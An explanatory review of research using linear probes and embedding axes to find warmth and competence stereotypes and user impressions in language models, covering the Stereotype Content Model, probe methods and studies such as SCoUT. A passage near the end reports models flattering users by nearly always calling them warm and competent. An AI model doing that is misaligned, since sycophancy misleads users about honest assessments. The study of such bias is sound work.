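# Stereotypes and Impressions of People in Language Models: What Linear Probes Show

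## Impressions, stereotypes and linear probes: the background

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about the person who wrote a message or the groups that a sentence mentions. Some of that information resembles human first impressions, such as how friendly or capable someone seems, and some resembles human stereotypes about gender, race, age and class. Researchers look for it with linear probes, simple statistical models that take activations as input and predict a property of the text or its author. This section covers both the probing method, which comes from computer science, and the categories it is applied to, which come from social psychology.

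### Impressions and stereotypes

An impression is a judgement of an individual's traits, formed from cues such as wording or appearance. For example, someone who reads a curt email may decide that its author is unfriendly. A stereotype is a generalisation about people's traits based on the group they belong to, such as the belief that old people are kind but forgetful. Deas and McKeown (2025) make the same distinction in *Artificial Impressions*, and use the term "artificial impressions" for patterns in a model's activations that resemble either one.

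In practice, impressions and stereotypes overlap. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, cite research in which listeners judge speakers of nonstandard dialects to be less competent but friendly. The listener forms an impression of one person from a stereotype about that person's group. Impressions and stereotypes are even harder to separate in a language model that has only a typed message to go on, since a single spelling or phrase can be a cue to the writer's mood, schooling and ethnicity at once.

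### The Stereotype Content Model

Probing for traits requires a scheme for labelling them. Deas and McKeown took theirs from the Stereotype Content Model, which Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002. Psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as a general dislike of a group. Fiske and colleagues argued that people want to know what a stranger or group intends and whether they can carry it out. Warmth is perceived friendliness and good intent, and competence is the perceived ability to act on one's intentions. Crossing the two gives four quadrants, each with its own emotion. The example groups below are American stereotypes as the 2002 paper described them.

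| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity: elderly people, disabled people, housewives | Admiration: one's own group, close allies |
| **Low warmth** | Contempt: welfare recipients, poor people | Envy: rich people, Asians, Jews, feminists |

The theory's novelty was its two mixed quadrants, where a group is seen as warm but not competent, or as competent but not warm. A flattering belief can therefore be part of a prejudice. Calling a group sweet helps to keep it subordinate, and calling a group clever helps to justify resenting it. The theory also predicts that groups seen as having high status will be seen as competent, and that groups seen as competing for power or resources will be seen as low in warmth.

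In the paper's first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on five-point scales. Competence was the average of five traits (competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent) and warmth the average of four (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere). The researchers asked how American society views each group and said that participants' personal beliefs were of no interest. The ratings therefore measure what people think other people believe, which matters when comparing a language model with them.

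The groups also change position between surveys. *The Stereotype Content Model*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, reproduces a chart of a later survey of a representative sample of American adults. In that survey, housewives are among the admired groups and feminists are in the quadrant for contempt. Both had different places in the 2002 scheme.

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) report in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that warmth and competence tend to correlate positively, though modestly, when people judge individuals (the halo effect), and often negatively when they judge groups. So a model whose impressions of users tend to be high on both traits or low on both may still stereotype groups as high on one and low on the other.

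The same review argues for the primacy of warmth, meaning that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. People recognise warmth words faster than competence words. Judgements made after seeing a face for a tenth of a second match unhurried ones more closely for trustworthiness than for competence. In a study of 200 trait terms, warmth had a weight of 0.58 in overall evaluations and competence 0.42. These findings are suggestive, but the idea is less secure than its fame implies. Its classic support is a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave students lists of adjectives that differed in whether they included "warm" or "cold". Nauts, Langner and colleagues' *Forming impressions of personality* (2014) repeated Asch's work. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, lists the attempt as failed, with no evidence for a primacy-of-warmth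 effect. Fiske later joined the proponents of four competing models to write Abele, Ellemers and colleagues' *Navigating the Social World* (2021), which acknowledges that research on the Stereotype Content Model had never tested this premise.

Those competing models mostly divide the same impressions into different dimensions. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, split warmth into morality and sociability, and found that people care most about the morality of their own group. Minescu, Leach and colleagues (2008), in *Generality and Specificity in Stereotypes of Out-group Power and Benevolence*, used power and benevolence to describe how people in Russia saw Chechens and Jews; power was the more important dimension for Jews and benevolence for Chechens. Another model adds a dimension for beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Abele and colleagues use a vertical dimension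 (getting ahead), which covers ability and assertiveness, and a horizontal one (getting along), which covers friendliness and morality. The choice of dimensions matters for probing because a "warmth" probe trained on labels that combine honesty with friendliness can't tell a friendly liar from an unfriendly but honest person.

The questionnaires themselves can also be flawed. *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales* (Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 107 published datasets from English-speaking and German participants. Only about 35% of the 1,093 measurement models had adequate dimensionality, meaning that the items measured the separate traits they were supposed to measure. When a language model's ratings don't match human ones, some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaires used to collect the human ratings.

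### How text becomes activations

Modern language models are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

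Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both animals and sport and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer that receives the vector x at a given position computes

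u = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

and hands x′ to the next layer. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it, which is why researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The activation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the model computes there for a piece of text, and researchers can train probes on activations from several places. The residual stream contains everything that the layers have accumulated so far, the MLP output contains only what one layer's MLP has just added, and an attention head's output contains only what that head has computed. Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, which appears in much of this research, has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers with 32 heads each, so probing every head means fitting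 1,024 probes. Deas and McKeown fitted separate probes to the MLP activations at each layer.

Researchers must also choose which tokens to read. In a model of this kind, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole message. But that vector also carries a lot of information about the token itself, which may be a full stop or a formatting marker, and about the next word. Averaging the vectors over all tokens reduces the influence of the last token and the next word, but dilutes a cue that appears in only one or two words. Neither choice is right in general, and results from one may not hold for the other.

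### The linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activation values. Write h for an activation with d numbers. The probe has one weight per number, collected in a vector w, and a constant b, and it computes the score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. There are three common ways to find w.

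Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels such as warm and cold. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), and chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for a warm message and 0 for a cold one, and the sum runs over the labelled messages. The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights. With thousands of activation values and perhaps a few hundred messages, a probe without any penalty can fit the labels perfectly by exploiting accidents.

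Ridge regression suits graded labels, such as a warmth rating from 1 to 5. It uses the score s itself as the prediction and minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty, Σ(y − s)² + λ‖w‖². Let X be the table of activations, with one row per message, and let y be the list of ratings. If y and each column of X are shifted to average zero, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

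The difference of class means needs no optimisation. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation over the warm messages and μ₀ is the average over the cold ones. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the zero point halfway between the two averages. Unlike the regressions, this method ignores how activation values vary together, which can change the result considerably.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and a researcher had labelled two messages warm and two cold. The warm messages have activations (3, 2) and (1, 0), and the cold ones have (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The warm average is (2, 1) and the cold average is (−2, −1), so the difference of means is w = (4, 2), with b = 0. A fifth message with activation (1, 2) scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. This is above zero, so the probe labels it warm.

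The other methods, on the same four messages (with labels of +1 and −1 for ridge regression), give this:

| Probe | Weights | Result for the fifth message |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (4, 2) | 8: warm |
| Logistic regression, λ = 0.5 | (0.87, 0.19) | probability 0.78: warm |
| Ridge regression, λ = 4 | (0.33, 0) | 0.33: weakly warm |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0 | (1, −1) | −1: cold |

All of these probes sort the four labelled messages correctly. They give different results for the fifth because the two activation values rise and fall together in the labelled messages but not in the new one. Real activations have thousands of values, so probes can differ in far more ways. Many different directions can therefore score well on familiar data, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of claims about "the" warmth direction in a model.

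### Scoring a probe

Researchers fit a probe on some of the labelled texts and test it on the rest. In another invented example, three new warm messages get probe scores of 8, 5 and −1, and three new cold ones get 2, −3 and −6.

F1 measures the quality of yes-or-no decisions. Precision is the share of messages labelled warm that really are warm, recall is the share of warm messages that the probe labels warm, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With a threshold of zero, the probe labels three messages warm and is right about two of them, and there are three warm messages in total. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.67. F1 should be reported with a baseline, because labelling every message warm would also give an F1 of 0.67 here, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

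AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The probe correctly orders eight of the nine pairs of a warm and a cold message, failing only on the pair with scores −1 and 2, so its AUC is 0.89. Moving the threshold changes F1 but not AUC.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, suits graded judgements. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If human readers rank the six messages in the same order as the probe, except that the third and fourth are swapped, then Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 0.94. The same probe on the same messages therefore scores 0.67, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the measure, so comparing scores across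 papers requires checking which measure each paper used.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for using a weighted sum to detect something as subtle as perceived warmth is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Early support came from vectors for single words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggests that one direction represents gender. If warmth is also a direction, a linear probe is the right tool to detect it. Because a linear probe is simple, it has little capacity to compute the answer from other information in the activations, as a more flexible probe might, so its success is better evidence that the information was already there in accessible form.

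The hypothesis is popular but rather loosely defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and many of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify their tools. The strong form, which covers all features, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Almost no result could refute the weak form, which covers only some features. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

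One of their cases, a small GPT model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games, shows how much the definition matters. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at predicting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% at predicting whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model's activations did contain the information about the board, but under a description that the researchers had not tried first. Psychologists devised the categories of warmth and competence for people, and a language model's activations may not divide along the same lines.

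### Three claims to keep apart

Reports that a model "has" a stereotype or an impression tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations, whether or not the model uses it. Accuracy well above a sensible baseline on new texts supports this claim. Control tasks, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels, help show how much of that accuracy is due to the probe itself.

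A probe that performs well may not measure the concept it is named after. Its score may also depend on a nuisance attribute, which is a property other than the target that is correlated with it. Length is a likely example. When Deas and McKeown had three models write messages in the voice of warm and cold users, the warm messages were longer on average for every model. Suppose the second number in the invented example tracked length. A long message with the activation (0, 4) would then score 8 on the difference-of-means probe, the same as the fifth message, even though its first number is zero. The probe would still do well on any test set in which warm messages were longer than cold ones.

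The claim that the model uses the information matters most for how it treats people. A writer's apparent class could be represented in every layer without affecting the reply. Deas and McKeown found that their probes' readings predict the quality of a model's response and how much it hedges, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the wording of a message could affect both the reading and the response. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations while the model runs, either by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction, or by erasure, which removes one, and then checking whether the output changes.

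## Evidence from how models represent named social groups

Researchers found stereotypes in word embeddings several years before they looked for them in the activations of large language models. A word embedding gives each word one vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for "nurse" is the same in every sentence, so a researcher can look it up without choosing a layer or a token.

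### Directions and axes in word embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each word with 300 numbers. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected occupation names onto the result. This projection is the same weighted sum as a probe's score, without the constant. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" near the male end. Ten American crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, and the rank correlation between their judgements and the projections was 0.51. The researchers asked about stereotypes because people agree on them more than on their own biases and may find them easier to discuss. The human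 benchmark is thus what people think the common view is, as in the surveys behind the Stereotype Content Model.

A direction based on a single pair of words is unreliable, since a word like "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs, such as "daughter" and "son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They compared this direction with the vectors for 327 occupations using the cosine, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1. The average absolute cosine was 0.08, while random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so gender is a small part of an occupation's vector, although that part follows familiar stereotypes. Gender also affects the similarity between words that don't mention it. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football",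 and by the researchers' measure gender explains 67% of its similarity to "softball".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words at speed and a faster response counts as a stronger association. Their version replaces reaction time with cosine. *The Moral Choice Machine*, a later paper that builds on the test, gives the association of a word w with two sets of words A and B as

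s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B)

If A contains female words and B male ones, a positive value means w is closer to the female words. The test reproduced a range of human biases in an embedding of ordinary web text. Caliskan and colleagues call some of these morally neutral (attitudes to insects and flowers), some problematic (race and gender) and some "simply veridical", because they match the actual distribution of men and women across careers. An embedding that places "nurse" near "she" may therefore reflect who works as a nurse, what people say about nurses, or both.

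Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, drew axes for warmth and competence in the same way. They took lists of seed words from psychology, such as "friendly" and "sincere" for warmth and "cold" and "dishonest" for its absence, and used the difference of means as the warmth direction. Another pair of lists gave the competence direction. Stack the two directions as the rows of a table D, and let v be the vector of a new word. The word's coordinates are then

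(warmth, competence) = (DDᵀ)⁻¹Dv

This formula finds the combination of the two directions that comes closest to v. The result can differ from projecting v onto each direction separately, because both axes run from mostly unpleasant words to mostly pleasant ones and so probably overlap. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, with warmth direction (2, 0) and competence direction (1, 1). A word at (1, 2) looks warm when compared with the warmth direction alone, because 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2 is positive. But (1, 2) equals −0.5 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 1), so the word is highly competent and slightly cold, and it looked warm only because the two directions overlap.

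Fraser and colleagues tested their axes on 3,159 words that were not in the seed lists. The best embedding put 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words on the correct side. About 70% of the warmth words in the full lexicon are cold, so 85% is good but only about 15 points better than calling every word cold. The weakest embedding, at 73%, did little better than that baseline.

Fraser and colleagues then placed 24 social groups on the two axes, and 67% landed in the quadrant that psychological surveys predict. They expected the vectors for the groups' names to be biased, so they instead averaged the vectors of words that crowd workers had supplied as stereotypes of each group. The result is therefore evidence about the workers' stereotypes, not about stereotypes in the embedding. The misses also fit this interpretation. For example, Arabs landed among the cold but competent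 groups, although the surveys had predicted cold and incompetent, probably because workers had written words such as "dangerous" that imply an ability to act.

### Extending the axes to contextual embeddings

In a modern language model, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, adapted the method to twelve models, including GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They told a model to write up to five example sentences for each seed word, without names or gendered pronouns. They then averaged each word's activations over its sentences and all layers, and built the axes from these averages.

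The best models classified new words almost as well as Fraser's embedding, with accuracies of 0.83 for warmth and 0.84 for competence. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo did worse, scoring as if they had given every word the same label on each axis. About 66% of the added warmth words are cold and 67% of the added competence words are competent, so GPT-2's accuracies of 0.66 and 0.67 match calling every word cold and competent. GPT-Neo's accuracies of 0.66 and 0.33 match calling every word cold and incompetent. When Schuster and colleagues moved the cut-off from zero to the average score, GPT-Neo rose to 0.76 and 0.71, so its axes did order the words sensibly, but zero was the wrong cut-off.

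Schuster and colleagues then projected 100 common American women's names and 100 men's names, using neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". Women's names scored relatively higher on warmth in all twelve models, and men's names scored relatively higher on competence in most of them. In GPT-Neo, women's names scored higher on both. In the OLMo model, the difference in competence was not significant. For nine pairs of gendered words, such as "aunt" and "uncle", the differences were mostly in the same direction but often too small to be significant with so few words. In the newer models, words for nonbinary and transgender people scored lower on warmth than the average for either set of gendered words.

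This is better evidence about how a model represents groups than the 2021 result, because the names' own activations determine where they fall. The axes also weren't fitted to the names, so there is no concern about a probe memorising its labels. But names carry other information, such as a person's likely age. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also suggests that labels and indirect cues aren't interchangeable. Its probes for explicit mentions of race and ethnicity picked out general terms such as "Asian" and "black", while its probes for indirect mentions picked out countries and regions, and the two overlapped only partially.

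### What two dimensions leave out

An axis can only show differences along the dimension the researcher chose. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) measured how much this matters by asking models open-ended questions about stereotypes. They gave GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 1,366 terms for 87 American social categories and asked for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each. They sorted the answers using dictionaries of more than 15,700 words.

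Fourteen kinds of content covered 88–94% of the models' answers about social groups, depending on the model. Four of these (sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness) make up warmth and competence. The others include status, political and religious beliefs, emotions, appearance, health, occupation, deviance and geographic origin. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3, so a probe for only warmth and competence would miss over a third of what these models write about groups. For example, much of what GPT-3.5 wrote about heterosexual people described them as not deviant ("normal", "average").

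The models' choice of topics closely matched that of people doing a similar task, with a correlation of at least 0.93 for each model across the fourteen kinds of content. They matched people much less closely on how positive each kind of content was, with correlations of only 0.11–0.27. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were more positive than people on average, which Nicolas and Caliskan attribute to safety training. The Llama 3 model, which had not had that training, was close to neutral.

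Even within warmth and competence, a group's position on each axis only partly describes its stereotype. Nicolas and Caliskan's *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (2024) distinguishes direction, which is how high or low a group is on a dimension, from representativeness, which is how much of the group's stereotype concerns that dimension. Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but in free descriptions they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. In GPT-3.5's answers, direction explained only 5–6% of the variation in representativeness across category terms. Two groups with the same score on a warmth probe could therefore have quite different stereotypes.

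### SCoUT: from forced choices to attention heads

*SCoUT* (Wu, Li and Xue, AAAI 2026) tries to connect a model's stated stereotypes with its activations. It measures stereotypes in the model's answers, looks for them in its attention heads, and then changes those heads' activations.

Wu and colleagues used 98 groups, mostly from the surveys behind the Stereotype Content Model. They gave a model two groups at a time and asked which was higher in warmth or in competence, repeating each comparison and presenting the groups in both orders. Forced choices avoid a weakness of direct ratings, which can leave many groups tied. When an earlier project had a model rate groups on a numerical scale, over a third of them received the same warmth score.

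Turning the choices into scores requires a model of how choices arise. Wu and colleagues used the one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each group i has a hidden score uᵢ (its utility) and an amount of noise σᵢ, and the probability of choosing group i over group j is

P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that teachers have a warmth score of 1.0 with noise 0.6, and lawyers a score of 0.2 with noise 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose teachers with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. Wu and colleagues chose the scores and noise levels that made the observed choices most likely, then rescaled the scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

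The fitted scores predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit. Accuracy ranged from 69% for warmth in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to about 95% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and prompts that asked for reasoning raised it in the weaker models. High accuracy shows that a model's choices are consistent enough to fit on a single scale. It doesn't show that the scores would predict choices about new groups, because every group in the left-out pairs also appeared in pairs used for the fit.

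Wu and colleagues next sorted the groups into four clusters by their scores and asked the model how much each group evokes each of the theory's four emotions.

| Cluster | Example groups | Emotion that peaks there (mean rating) |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth, high competence | Doctors, teachers | Admiration (3.58) |
| Low warmth, high competence | CEOs, lawyers | Envy (2.52) |
| High warmth, low competence | Housekeepers, southerners | Pity (3.26) |
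| Low warmth, low competence | Criminals, goths | Contempt (2.62) |

The number of clusters is no evidence for the theory, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four. The emotions are better evidence, although the training data may well include the survey results for many of these groups, which were published years ago. Newer models also produce mixed stereotypes for groups outside the classic surveys. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate 34 regional identities. Warmth and competence correlated negatively in all six, from −0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 in GPT-5.4, where the correlation was not significant.

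Wu and colleagues gave the model a neutral prompt that contained a group's name and a short description of warmth or competence. They averaged each attention head's output over the prompt and fitted a ridge regression probe to predict the group's score from that average. The best head reached a rank correlation of 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, and the top 1% of heads averaged 0.73 and 0.79. The strongest heads were in the upper-middle layers. Because the prompt also described the trait, the correlations might be weaker for a prompt that only mentioned the group.

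### How far to trust the best head

Wu and colleagues describe splitting the pairwise choices into training and test data, but they don't mention holding out any groups for the head probes. If they fitted and scored the probes on the same 98 groups, the correlations are weak evidence of what the heads represent. Llama 3.3 70B, which they used for most of their results, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and every head outputs 128 numbers. A regression with 128 weights and no penalty can usually match any 98 scores perfectly, even random ones.

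Ridge regression does have a penalty, and the paper's own numbers suggest that it was heavy. On scores with a standard deviation of one, the ten highest and ten lowest of 98 groups should differ by about 3.5. The predictions of the top 20 heads differed by only 0.087 for warmth and 0.125 for competence, so the probes had shrunk nearly everything towards the average. But even a heavy penalty doesn't prevent a flattering result. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to Xᵀy, and if the activations were pure independent noise, the expected correlation between the predictions and the scores they were fitted to would be roughly

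√(d / (d + n + 1))

where d is the number of activation values and n the number of groups. With d = 128 and n = 98 this is 0.75, close to the average that Wu and colleagues report for their top heads. A lighter penalty would push it towards 1. Real activation values rise and fall together, which leaves less room for such accidents, so the figure for an actual head would probably be lower. Refitting the probes to shuffled scores would settle the matter, but the paper reports no such comparison.

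Choosing the best of the model's 5,120 heads can also inflate the correlation, even on held-out groups. If no head contained relevant information and each gave an independent chance correlation on 98 unseen groups, the highest would still be almost 0.4. On a test set of 20 groups, it would be about 0.7. The reported peaks of 0.83 and 0.90 are above both figures, so selection alone can't explain them, but selection combined with scoring on the training groups might.

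The remedy is to choose the head and the penalty on some groups and then score that choice on others. The held-out groups should also differ in kind from those used to make the choice. SCoUT's list includes combinations such as "poor White", and a probe that has learned about the word "poor" from one group will do well on another group with that word, even if the model has no general representation of competence. Two recent papers use stricter designs. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) keeps 20% of its items for testing and adds control tasks with random labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts its scenarios into eight types, trains on seven and tests on the eighth. The equivalent for SCoUT would be to hold out every occupation, or every group whose name mentions money.

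Wu and colleagues ran one test on material that was not used to fit the probes. They applied the probes they had fitted to groups to sentences containing descriptive words, such as "The person is known as friendly by others". For each dimension, they compared the 25 words that people had rated highest with the 25 rated lowest.

| Gap between high and low scorers | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
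| Groups (top 10 and bottom 10) | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Descriptive words (top 25 and bottom 25) | 0.081 | 0.038 |

This answers much of the objection. Weights that had captured only chance patterns in 98 groups would not tend to give "friendly" a higher score than "hostile", and the choice of heads can't have contributed, because the heads were chosen before the words were used. Nearly the whole gap carried over for warmth, but less than a third did for competence, even though competence had the stronger correlation.

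Wu and colleagues suggest that people judge competence from status and warmth from context, and that the training text reflects this. But the competence probes may mostly detect status. Doctors and CEOs have higher status than housekeepers, whereas a word like "clever" has little to do with status. Status would then be a nuisance attribute that correlates with competence across groups. The warmth probes may likewise detect general pleasantness, because warm words are also pleasant, and a pleasantness probe would separate them just as well. Applying the warmth probes to competence words would help distinguish warmth from pleasantness. The test also used only the extremes of the word list, where any relevant signal is easiest to find.

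### What the steering adds

Wu and colleagues then steered the model along the probes' directions in the selected heads. In their main test, the model wrote reviews of professors from eight combinations of race and gender, and a classifier scored how communal the language was, meaning how much it stressed friendliness and care for others. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 with a steering multiplier of −30 and 86.7 with +30. Fifteen of the sixteen changes were in the intended direction. The exception was the Hispanic man, whose score rose from 49.4 to 57.0 when it should have fallen.

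A direction that reflected only noise would be unlikely to raise friendliness when added and lower it when subtracted. Together with the word test, the steering result is better evidence of a real warmth direction than the correlation of 0.83. Comparing it with random directions of the same size would make it stronger. For competence, the only steering evidence is a few example texts, such as an intern's talk that becomes more confident.

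The result has less to do with stereotypes than the paper implies. Steering made the reviews friendlier for all eight groups but didn't even out the model's treatment of them. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 14 points without steering, 15 when steering up and 26 when steering down. The result shows that a direction derived from scores for groups also controls friendly wording, but not that the model relies on that direction when it treats groups differently.

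### Knowing a stereotype and holding it

Even a probe that passed every test above might be detecting the model's information about what people think of a group, rather than any judgement by the model itself. A historian of antisemitism can list stereotypes about Jews without believing them. A language model needs the same information to recognise an insult or explain why a joke is offensive, and a probe could decode it even if the model never acted on the stereotypes.

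Most of the prompts in this research test for knowledge of stereotypes. Nicolas and Caliskan told the models to answer as most people in American society would, partly because more direct questions triggered warnings about bias. They also asked GPT-3.5 for characteristics "that you believe describe" each group, and their conclusions about direction and representativeness held. They suggest that models may not distinguish much between cultural and "personal" stereotypes. That may be right, but the same result would appear if the direct question retrieved the cultural stereotype again.

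Forced choices make the problem worse. Someone who believes that lawyers and teachers are equally warm, but has to pick the warmer one, will probably fall back on the common stereotype. A model that does the same will look consistent across thousands of pairs. SCoUT's scores are therefore a good measure of which stereotypes a model can reproduce, but not of which ones it holds. Schuster and colleagues' work on women's and men's names avoids this difficulty because no prompt asked for a comparison. However, an association in the activations may still reflect how people write.

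In practice, a language model can be said to hold a stereotype to the extent that it applies it to individuals when nobody has asked what people think. This definition avoids requiring conviction, which is hard to define for a model. Testing for it requires tasks about particular people, such as writing references or, as in Deas and McKeown's probes, responding to a user's message. SCoUT's professor reviews are such a task. If the model applied the stereotype that women are warmer, its unsteered reviews of women should be more communal than those of men. The reviews of women averaged 57.3, against 58.8 for men.

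## Evidence from probes for warmth and competence in users' messages

Chatbot users rarely say which groups they belong to, so any impression a model forms of them usually has to come from the wording of their messages. Deas and McKeown (EMNLP, November 2025) tested whether warmth and competence can be decoded from such messages, using three fairly small open models (Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B).

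### Asking the models directly

Deas and McKeown asked models directly for their impressions of users. They had each model write messages in the voice of users with particular traits, then gave each message back to the model that wrote it and asked whether the writer was warm or cold, or competent or incompetent. In the first-person version, the user sent the message and then asked for the model's impression "of *me*". In the third-person version, the question was about the author of a quoted text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the trait in the original writing instruction.

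| Accuracy (share of positive answers) | Warmth, "me" | Warmth, the author | Competence, "me" | Competence, the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 48% (100%) | 62% (21%) | 52% (100%) | 60% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52% (96%) | 81% (53%) | 52% (98%) | 65% (58%) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48% (99%) | 74% (68%) | 57% (75%) | 61% (60%) |

The first-person answers were close to chance in accuracy because the models nearly always chose the positive word. Llama-3.2 1B answered "warm" every time and was right about 48% of the time, because that was the share of messages labeled warm. The third-person answers varied more and were 60% to 81% accurate. The models could therefore often tell a hostile message from a friendly one, but their answers to the user didn't reflect this.

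Deas and McKeown connect the positive answers with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. They suggest that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, may bring it out. Their evidence for this is thin. Without post-training, Llama-3.1 8B chose "warm" for only 48% of first-person messages, but the other two models still chose it for about 97% or more, and all three chose "competent" for more than 99%.

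### Writing messages to order

Since the models' own reports were unreliable, Deas and McKeown used probes instead, which need labelled messages. They took adjectives from a psychologists' dictionary of stereotype words. Words for sociability and morality counted towards warmth, and words for ability and agency towards competence. This gave 131 warmth traits, from "hospitable" to "evil", and 104 competence traits, from "brilliant" to "helpless".

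They then told each model to write a sample message from a user with one of these traits, or with one of each kind, talking to a helpful chatbot. Each instruction produced ten messages, and pairs of traits appeared in both orders, so every model wrote

10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830

messages. For a caring but unintelligent user, Llama-3.1 8B wrote a misspelt request for help with a new laptop and email. For an understanding and motivated one, it wrote a tidy request for the first steps in planning a budget. Every warmth trait met every competence trait, which is a sensible design because a warmth probe can't do well on these messages just by detecting competence.

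Four researchers in language processing checked whether the messages conveyed the intended traits. They saw two messages at a time, one high and one low on the dimension in question, with the other trait held constant. They chose the one that they thought other people would find warmer or more competent. Their agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 overall, 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. Kappa corrects for lucky guesses:

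κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally likely options c is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.68 means that the annotators agreed with the labels on about 84% of pairs. That is good support for the labels, although picking the warmer of two messages is easier than judging one message alone, which is what the probes had to do.

### How well the probes did

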